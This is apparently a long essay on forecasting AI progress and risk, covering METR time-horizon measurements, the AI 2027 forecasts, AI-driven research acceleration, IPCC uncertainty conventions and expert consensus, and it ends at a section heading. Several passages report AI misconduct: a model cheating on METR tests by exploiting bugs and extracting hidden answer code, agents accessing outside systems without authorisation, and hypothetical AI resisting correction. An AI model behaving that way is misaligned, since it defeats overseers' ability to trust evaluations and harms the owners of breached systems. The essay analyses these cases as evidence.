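A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

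Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, a model from the spring of 2025, at around 110 minutes. A year later, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The horizon had doubled about three times in a year, or once every four months, compared with once every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

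These results are measurements, but predicting when models will complete longer tasks requires extrapolating the trend. A task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings beyond 16 hours. Models would reach tasks of that length in 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and in 49 months if each takes seven. The data can't show which pace, if either, will continue.

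### Too few long tasks

METR's figures are least reliable for the most capable models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, so a model that can do nearly all of them is too capable for the test to measure well. METR (2026) introduced a new set with more long tasks in January, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes on the new set and 137 on the old one, although the model had not changed. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the new set.

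The ranges are wide even well inside that limit. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the ends of that range are about nine months of progress apart.

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. R&D World reports how much the result depended on how METR treated such attempts.

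| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding the attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. This is why the range for that estimate extends to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

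How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on what someone wants to know. A customer who wants honest work should count them as failures. Someone who worries about what the model could do if it tried has a reason to discard them, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it would fail without cheating. METR had to make the same kind of choice as the pathologists in Douglas's dioxin case.

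METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

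These results matter for extrapolation because developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is good. The trend in time horizons may therefore be a poor guide to when AI could direct research, which it would have to do to improve itself without people.

The tasks are also unlike most work. They all involved software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that METR has fewer reliable data on other activities, such as driving. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart is misleading even for software. He compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, and found that models managed much shorter tasks in messy real work. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also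 grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. These findings seriously challenge the extrapolations, though the growth data cover only a few months at one company, and staff choose which tasks they hand to an AI.

### A forecast built on trends

The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, combines such trends in a model of when AI will take over AI research. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

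In its mid-2026 version, the group gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the speed-up now, U is the speed-up an automated coder would provide, and the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, chose these values:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed-up, u | 2 | Judgement, between a METR study (1.04 to 1.2) and a survey of Anthropic's staff (about 4) |
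| Doubling time of the gain, d | 5 months | Judgement, longer than the 3.5 months or so that staff surveys suggest |
| Speed-up from an automated coder, U | 20 | Judgement, somewhat below the 32 that the group's full model gives |

The result is 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months. The wait becomes 33 months if the present speed-up is 1.2, and 13 months if it is 4. The full model includes measured quantities, such as the growth of computing power, but the date depends heavily on numbers that someone had to estimate by judgment.

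Programmers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are a poor substitute for measurement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a trial in which METR timed experienced programmers with and without the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

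Kokotajlo found it striking that the model gave about the same date whether he based it on programmers' speed-up, time horizons or AI companies' revenue. The agreement between these dates would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each. The group concedes that its members may have chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. They also adjust the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

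The version behind *AI 2027* relied more on time horizons and allowed for faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In 2025 titotal objected that neither theory nor data gave much support for this curve, although it largely determines the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months whether the starting horizon is one minute or one day.

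The modellers accepted some of titotal's criticisms but defended the curve's general shape. They argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI ever exists. The argument is fair, but it doesn't show when the curve will bend, and the forecast depends on that timing. The group now considers disagreement over this curve a major weakness of the method, which is one reason it prefers to use programmers' speed-up.

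### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

*AI 2027* made predictions that people could soon check. In August 2025, a reader in tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of that month on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best score was then 75%, and by the end of the year it had reached only 80.9%. Another reader noted that the scenario's fastest curve showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. By April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours.

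The AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that events had moved at 70 to 90% of its scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included. The estimate left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The group predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was off by much less than many critics expected, and a forecaster who assumed no progress would have done much worse. Nothing in the first year tested the later part of the scenario, in which people lose control, so the group's success on pace doesn't confirm that part.

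Epoch AI analysed a broader set of predictions for 2025 from a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
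| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They did much better on benchmarks than the participants in the 2022 tournament, though they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three. They did worse on revenue and public opinion, where they had less data to extrapolate from. People who expected AI to be able to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark results gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term view.

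Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forecasts of artificial general intelligence as a whole. They rate the growth of computing power as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one, because no forecast of the event has yet reached its predicted date. An older study they cite compared 95 predictions about AI and could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts' or from past predictions that had failed. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft and RAND's staff checked it, so it may lean towards views common in print.

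They put some trust in the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models, but warn that forecasters share social circles and incentives, which can produce the same errors in all three. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became an industry-wide target, and companies that believed it invested enough to keep up.

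### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Some researchers expect AI to improve itself faster and faster once it can do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far this had gone at the company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with internal test scores, training data and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

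Measured test scores began to rise about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR judged that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration, but it describes that estimate as very uncertain. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the acceleration. The tests cover work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

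Outsiders can't check the judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR concedes that readers have to trust it more than is ideal. Companies have also had some control over other METR reports. OpenAI had to approve the text about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could edit the summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 in METR (2026) before METR signed off on it. For most readers, then, the finding about acceleration is closer to expert testimony than to an experiment they could repeat.

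Still, METR's estimate surprised people who knew the subject well. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. If the estimate is right, these forecasts were too low.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had also set itself a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and in August 2026 it did not believe it had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the new findings suggested that it had. But a range from 1.3 to 3 includes values both above and below the threshold.

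Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosive acceleration would follow. An explosion requires a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement in AI speeds up research, which leads to another improvement r times as large. If r is 0.5, a gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit. In either case, a company could see progress double early on.

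Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent any such speed-up. It doesn't rule out a shortage later, when AI provides plenty of research labour but experiments still need scarce chips.

### Novices in a laboratory

A randomised trial, unlike a trend, can show whether AI causes a change. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The trial found no significant benefit from AI. Of the novices who had it, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't.

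With groups of equal size, those percentages correspond to four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough 95% range for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Weinberg's mouse experiment is an extreme case of the same need for a larger sample.

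The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, and it didn't test people who already had training. It also can't show what later models will do, since a model that explains a failed step better or recognises the mistake from a photograph might help where earlier ones did not.

Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help with biology. In Epoch AI's own survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. One way for a model to qualify for the high rating was to give people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat.

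The rating and the trial are compatible. OpenAI judged what its models might make possible, while Hong and colleagues counted what beginners achieved in the laboratory, where practical skill matters as well as advice. The fact that experts expected too little in 2025 doesn't show that they will do so again. Researchers could learn more by repeating the trial with a larger group for each generation of models, although new models might come out before each trial was finished. Even if a trial found a clear benefit, it would provide only one of the quantities needed to model the risk of biological attack.

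### Agents that went beyond their limits

In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories accessed external computer systems without authorisation. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites, with little supervision.

These incidents support the claim that capable agents sometimes use methods their developers did not allow, and that developers can't yet reliably confine them. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which METR observed under known conditions, is further evidence. Sceptics could once reply that such worries came from thought experiments or from artificial tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anyone who predicted that existing safeguards would be sufficient was wrong.

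The incidents don't test the main steps to catastrophe. An agent may break into a system to help with its current task and have no aim that lasts beyond that task. To show that AI systems seek power for themselves, researchers would need evidence that the systems pursue the same unwanted goal across many unrelated tasks, even when this hinders the task at hand. The incidents also don't show whether people could stop a much stronger system.

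Counting incidents doesn't give a reliable rate either. The public hears only about incidents that someone detected and disclosed, and the count also depends on how many agents are running. If companies run ten times as many agents and incidents triple, the number of incidents per agent has fallen by 70%.

### What would count as a failed prediction

The usual argument for catastrophe has several steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, it acquires goals that its developers did not intend, the developers fail to notice or correct this in time, and the AI gains enough power to keep people from regaining control. Experiments on present systems provide evidence mostly about the early steps.

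Critics object that errors accumulate over a long argument, and titotal notes that multiplying many uncertain estimates tends to give results spread over orders of magnitude. If each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. The accumulated error makes the answer less certain, but not necessarily too high. Those who expect catastrophe reply that the steps are not independent, because a very capable system would be both harder to correct and better at gaining power. They also think there is more than one route to disaster, so blocking one may not be enough.

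Sceptics have an advantage in principle because they need only one step on each route to fail. But if they are confident that a particular step will fail, they are also making a prediction, and it may turn out to be wrong.

Both sides can say in advance what would count against them:

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will soon take over AI research | No automated coder by the mid-2030s, although companies kept investing |
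| AI research will then accelerate out of control | AI does nearly all the research, but progress stays steady or slows |
| Very capable AI will resist correction | Systems that could evade oversight accept correction in years of varied tests they don't recognise as tests |
| Present methods will reach a plateau | Models from training runs costing $10 billion or more cope well with truly new problems and long chains of reasoning |
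| People will keep control by ordinary means | A company tries to shut down an AI system and fails for weeks |

The fourth test comes from Sarma and colleagues, who admit that nobody yet knows how to tell real understanding of new problems from clever reuse of old solutions. Without an agreed way to tell, sceptics can call any success imitation. They also note that a system better than people in 80% of fields might be close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains.

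The forecasts of those who expect catastrophe are also hard to refute. The AI Futures Project's forecasts apply only if developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a legal slowdown would leave them untested. Halstead gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. If there is no slowdown and no automated coder exists by then, the evidence would favor someone who had given it a 20% chance over Halstead by 4 to 1. But this would mainly show that he was wrong about timing, and the danger might only have been postponed.

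The hardest claim to test is that a dangerous AI would behave well while it was weak, because it would know that people could still switch it off. On this view, good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. But anyone who counts the incidents of 2026 as evidence of danger must also count a long quiet period as evidence against it. Suppose a researcher thinks serious incidents have a 60% chance of occurring in a given year if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A year with incidents doubles her odds on catastrophe, and a year without them multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

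## How scientific assessment panels state their confidence

Surveys and tournaments record what many individual experts believe, but governments usually want a single statement they can act on. They may therefore ask a panel of scientists to review the research and agree on what it supports. The best-known panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988. Scientists write its reports without pay, other experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

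The authors have to deal with research they disagree with, thousands of comments expose mistakes, and a government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later. But wording that everyone accepts may hide how much the authors disagreed, and may omit a danger that they couldn't agree how to describe.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC's three working groups used to express uncertainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the physical science group mostly stated how likely an outcome was, while the group on the effects of climate change also stated how confident it was that its analysis was correct. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set common rules for all three.

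Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. They have no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the two ratings without a confidence level.

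In the IPCC's 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The 2010 rules removed the numbers, so a confidence level is no longer a probability. Probabilities now belong to a separate scale of likelihood.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
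| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. How much scientists know about a quantity determines what authors may report about it.

| What scientists can say about a quantity | What the authors report |
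|---|---|
| Very little, because it is ambiguous, poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| Whether it will rise or fall, or its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | Likelihood, if possible, and otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or a range | Likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, including its tails |

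In the last two cases, authors should have high or very high confidence in the analysis, and if they do, they needn't state it. If their confidence is lower, they can state it alongside the likelihood. For example, the IPCC's 2013 report found that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. "Medium confidence" means that this probability depends on incomplete evidence, since there were no thermometers for most of those centuries and scientists have to infer temperatures from tree rings, ice cores and similar traces.

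A fair die also has about a 66% chance of landing on four or less, but everyone can be very confident of that figure. Confidence therefore plays a similar role to the probability that the argument is sound in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula. But the IPCC doesn't express confidence as a number, so a reader can't combine the two ratings into an overall probability.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Each author might therefore write down an estimate before the discussion starts, as in the IDEA protocol. Experts also tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of the system, a form of model uncertainty. Because unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails in words when they can't give numbers.

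### The missing part of the 2007 sea-level range

That advice came three years after a well-known failure to communicate a tail risk. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s across all its emissions scenarios. These figures left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Scientists had recently seen some glaciers speed up, but the published models could not yet project what would happen next.

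The report disclosed the omission in the heading of the table and added that the top of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the extra ice loss grew in proportion to warming. It also said that larger values couldn't be excluded, and it gave no upper limit. Many readers nevertheless treated 59 centimetres as the upper limit. The previous report, in 2001, had given a top figure of 88 centimetres, so some newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its estimate of the danger.

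The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb gave a misleading range because they didn't realise that their model left out a reaction. The IPCC knew that its sea-level range left out rapid ice loss, and had a respectable reason not to invent a number for it. But anyone who copied the range without the heading that stated this omission was in effect assuming that rapid ice loss would add nothing to sea-level rise.

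By 2013 the models had improved, and the IPCC projected a rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 under the highest emissions. About 90% of the models' results fell within this range, but the IPCC called it only "likely", with medium confidence, because the models might share faults. This was a sensible correction for overconfidence, but it left up to a one in three chance that the true value would fall outside the range. If that chance is the same on each side, there is up to about a 17% chance of a rise of more than 98 centimetres, and someone designing a sea wall needs to know how much higher the sea could rise. The IPCC thought that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

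### A number for the tail

Ice sheet models were still severely limited, so in 2018 Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 ice sheet experts for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They weighted the answers with Cooke's model; Cooke was a co-author. *Ice sheet contributions to sea level rise in 2100* (Westaway) shows the results of drawing 50,000 random values from the combined probability distributions.

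For a world 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the median estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. Other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater, would add to this, so the 90% range for the total rise extended beyond two metres. The estimated chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres by 2200 was 5%.

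The experts also had to judge whether the ice sheets would behave alike, since a warmer ocean could destabilise several parts of Antarctica at once. Suppose the contributions of three ice sheets each have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The standard deviation of their total is 20 × √3, or about 35 centimetres, if they are independent, and 60 centimetres if they rise and fall together exactly. Bamber and colleagues found that accounting for this dependence raised their estimates by roughly 15%.

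Bamber and colleagues compare their upper value with the IPCC's, although the two have different chances of being exceeded. They note that their two metres is more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's 2013 report. Their value has a 5% chance of being exceeded, while the IPCC's 98 centimetres was the top of a likely range and has about a 17% chance. At the 17% level, the experts' figure is 174 centimetres, which is still much higher than the IPCC's, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of more than two.

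Cooke's test also probably can't show who understands the tail. An expert may judge measurable facts about ice very well and still have no idea whether an unobserved kind of collapse is about to begin. The experts' views were also not independent. According to GlobalMass' *Plain language summary*, the high estimates for 2200 are partly due to poorly understood processes such as marine ice cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs break under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. A widely read 2016 modelling study had made this process prominent. In 2019, after the experts had given their estimates, Tamsin Edwards and colleagues found that the process wasn't needed to explain past ice loss. If many of the experts had relied on the 2016 study, they would have shared its errors.

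These objections are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they don't justify going back to a range that leaves out ice-sheet collapse. In its 2021 report, the IPCC kept the two kinds of evidence separate. It gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100 for very high emissions, and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A planner can learn from this that the danger exists and that nobody has a reliable probability for it.

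### Caution and alarm

Some researchers think the 2007 omission was part of a pattern. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to underestimate how fast and how severely the climate will change. For example, satellites showed the sea rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate for those years had been below 2. Arctic sea ice had also shrunk faster than most models projected. Brysse and colleagues blamed the values of science itself, arguing that scientists admire restraint and distrust strong emotion, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one.

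The explanation is plausible, but it rests on selected cases, and other cases suggest the opposite. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, and the actual rate since then has been closer to 0.2°C. The 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. An outside review in 2010 found that the IPCC's group on the effects of climate change had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote both the 2013 paper and the ice-sheet study, so the two are not fully independent criticisms of the IPCC.

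Panels on a feared technology could have the opposite bias and overstate the risks. A climate scientist who exaggerates can expect public attacks, whereas a member of a panel on AI risk may be more afraid of missing a danger than of exaggerating one. People who worry about a technology are also more likely to spend months writing about its risks. The biologists who drew up the first rules for recombinant DNA later relaxed them considerably, although their early caution was reasonable given what they knew.

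AI panels also face pressure to reassure, since AI companies employ many of the best-informed people and governments may not want to slow a profitable industry. Nobody can measure the panels' net bias yet, because transformative AI has produced no outcomes to compare with their projections, whereas Brysse and colleagues could compare projections with measured sea levels.

### The International AI Safety Report

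The closest equivalent to an IPCC report for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2025) describes it as an imitation of the IPCC, with 96 experts contributing to the first full edition in January 2025. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, that edition made no policy recommendations. Its contributors included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy.

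The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern machine learning. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the content, so governments didn't have to approve each line. This makes it easier to publish findings that governments dislike, but also easier for governments to ignore them.

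The International AI Safety Report mostly describes uncertainty in ordinary words. Where experts disagree, it sets out the competing views and the gaps in the evidence instead of giving a compromise figure. For instance, it reports that experts differ widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The 2024 interim version also included an objection from Ireland's member of the advisory panel, who feared that the report's language would make the future seem bleak whatever anyone did.

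This approach avoids the false precision of a joint estimate, but it can leave readers with little to go on. The 2026 edition lists three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030: it could slow down or level off, continue at its present pace, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. Present trends are consistent with continued improvement. Hardly anyone could disagree, because almost every possible future fits one of the three descriptions. A minister would also want to know whether sharp acceleration has a 2% or a 40% chance. The IPCC's rules would also require authors with so little agreed evidence to withhold a probability, but they would have to state that the evidence was limited and the agreement low.

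The report calls the resulting problem for governments the evidence dilemma. If they act early on thin evidence, they may impose ineffective or harmful measures that can be hard to remove. If they wait for strong evidence, the technology may first cause damage they could have prevented. Climate scientists know a version of this dilemma, but they have decades of measurements, while AI systems can change substantially in the year or so between editions of the report. The February edition, for example, appeared months before AI agents from several laboratories broke into outside computer systems.

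The first edition described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which evidence would trigger which precaution, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The first works only if warning signs appear in time. The second reverses the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor object to when the restriction rests on contested beliefs.

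### A warning from more than 20 researchers

A group can also write a joint statement without an official panel. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published one in September 2026. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could soon do most of the work of improving AI, and that this might compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, as well as Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

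The argument has several stages, and the evidence gets weaker as it goes on:

1. AI already does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported that the share its systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months.
2. AI may take over all of this research within a few years. "Some experts" think so, and Stan reports that the authors cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.
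3. Copies of these systems could then do the work of millions of top researchers, and each generation would help to build a better one. Preliminary evidence suggests that this feedback could outweigh obstacles such as diminishing returns.
4. People might lose control of the resulting systems, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction.

The authors give no probability for the explosion. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that they consider it far from certain, and that a shortage of computing power, long training runs or work that is hard to automate could prevent it. They are much more definite about policy, and want governments, for example, to place auditors inside AI companies and develop ways to slow or stop risky research.

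The IPCC's rules require authors to rate a cause separately from an effect that depends on it. Under these rules, the first stage would probably get a fairly good rating for evidence, although the figures come from companies measuring themselves. The third stage would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and therefore no confidence level. Saying that something "could" happen is compatible with a 1% or a 60% chance. Such a statement can still justify preparation if the harm would be great enough, but readers shouldn't take the authors' fame as a sign of high probability.

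The selection of authors also differs from the IPCC's, which relies on public nominations by governments and observer organisations. Chan and colleagues are a mix of academics, company researchers and independent experts, but the published summary of their paper doesn't explain who invited them or whether anyone declined. Prominent critics are missing. HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part. Days later he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Taken literally as a probability, zero is a far stronger claim than anything in the paper. LeCun also has his own interests, since he is starting an AI company.

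### When agreement is evidence

The number of people who sign a statement shows very little by itself. If only 1% of 10,000 AI researchers held a view, there would still be 100 of them, more than enough to write a paper with 22 authors. If 22 researchers picked at random all held the view, that would be strong evidence that nearly everyone in the field agreed, though not that they were right. Even if 80% of researchers held the view, the chance of all 22 holding it would be 0.8^22, or about 0.7%.

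A panel's agreement is evidence for a claim only if the members would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. If the organisers invite only people who already believe the claim, the panel will agree whether or not it is true, so by Bayes' rule the agreement leaves the odds on the claim unchanged. The same is true of any panel that has to reach a common text, since its members will agree on some text whatever the facts are. In that case only the content of the text can be evidence, and a vague text is weak evidence because the members could have agreed on it under almost any facts.

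The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed in 2013 that a consensus probably reflects knowledge if it draws on varied lines of evidence, if the people who agree come from diverse backgrounds, and if they share standards for what counts as evidence. Agreement that the planet is warming meets these conditions well. Thermometers, satellites, shrinking glaciers and rising seas all indicate it, and different teams study them. Those teams could also have found no warming. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the published temperature records and set up a project to reanalyse them, partly with money from a foundation linked to opponents of climate policy. In 2011 his team reported nearly the same warming as the other teams. Because he had doubted the records, his agreement was stronger evidence than that of another scientist who had expected the result.

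Some of the agreement on AI has a similar basis. METR's staff didn't expect to find that research at Anthropic had accelerated substantially, so they could evidently have reported the opposite. Opinions about what happens after full automation are much less independent. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and is an author of the September paper, and TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów* describes him as head of the UN's group of AI experts. Similar warnings from all three sources would not be three separate confirmations.

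Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, makes a related complaint in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026). He thinks that young employees of AI companies worry about superintelligence because the people around them constantly talk about it. This may explain some of their agreement, but it doesn't fit authors such as Hinton, who had long careers before the subject became fashionable. Jordan also thinks it is very harmful that the topic now dominates public debate. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about how likely an intelligence explosion is.

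Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. The staff may know more, since they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. They may also have absorbed their colleagues' expectations, or have joined these companies because they already expected explosive growth. To test this, researchers could show academics the companies' internal evidence and record their estimates before they discuss it with anyone. If the academics moved towards the staff's view, the evidence would explain the staff's agreement better than their surroundings would.

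## Ways to express ignorance in numbers

A forecaster may give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and give each player in a tennis match a 50% chance of winning because she has never heard of either. She has plenty of evidence about coins and none about the players, but the two numbers are the same. To distinguish such cases, the IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, but it expresses confidence in words, which nobody can use in a calculation. Decision theorists and statisticians have tried to express the lack of evidence in numbers.

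### Ellsberg's urns

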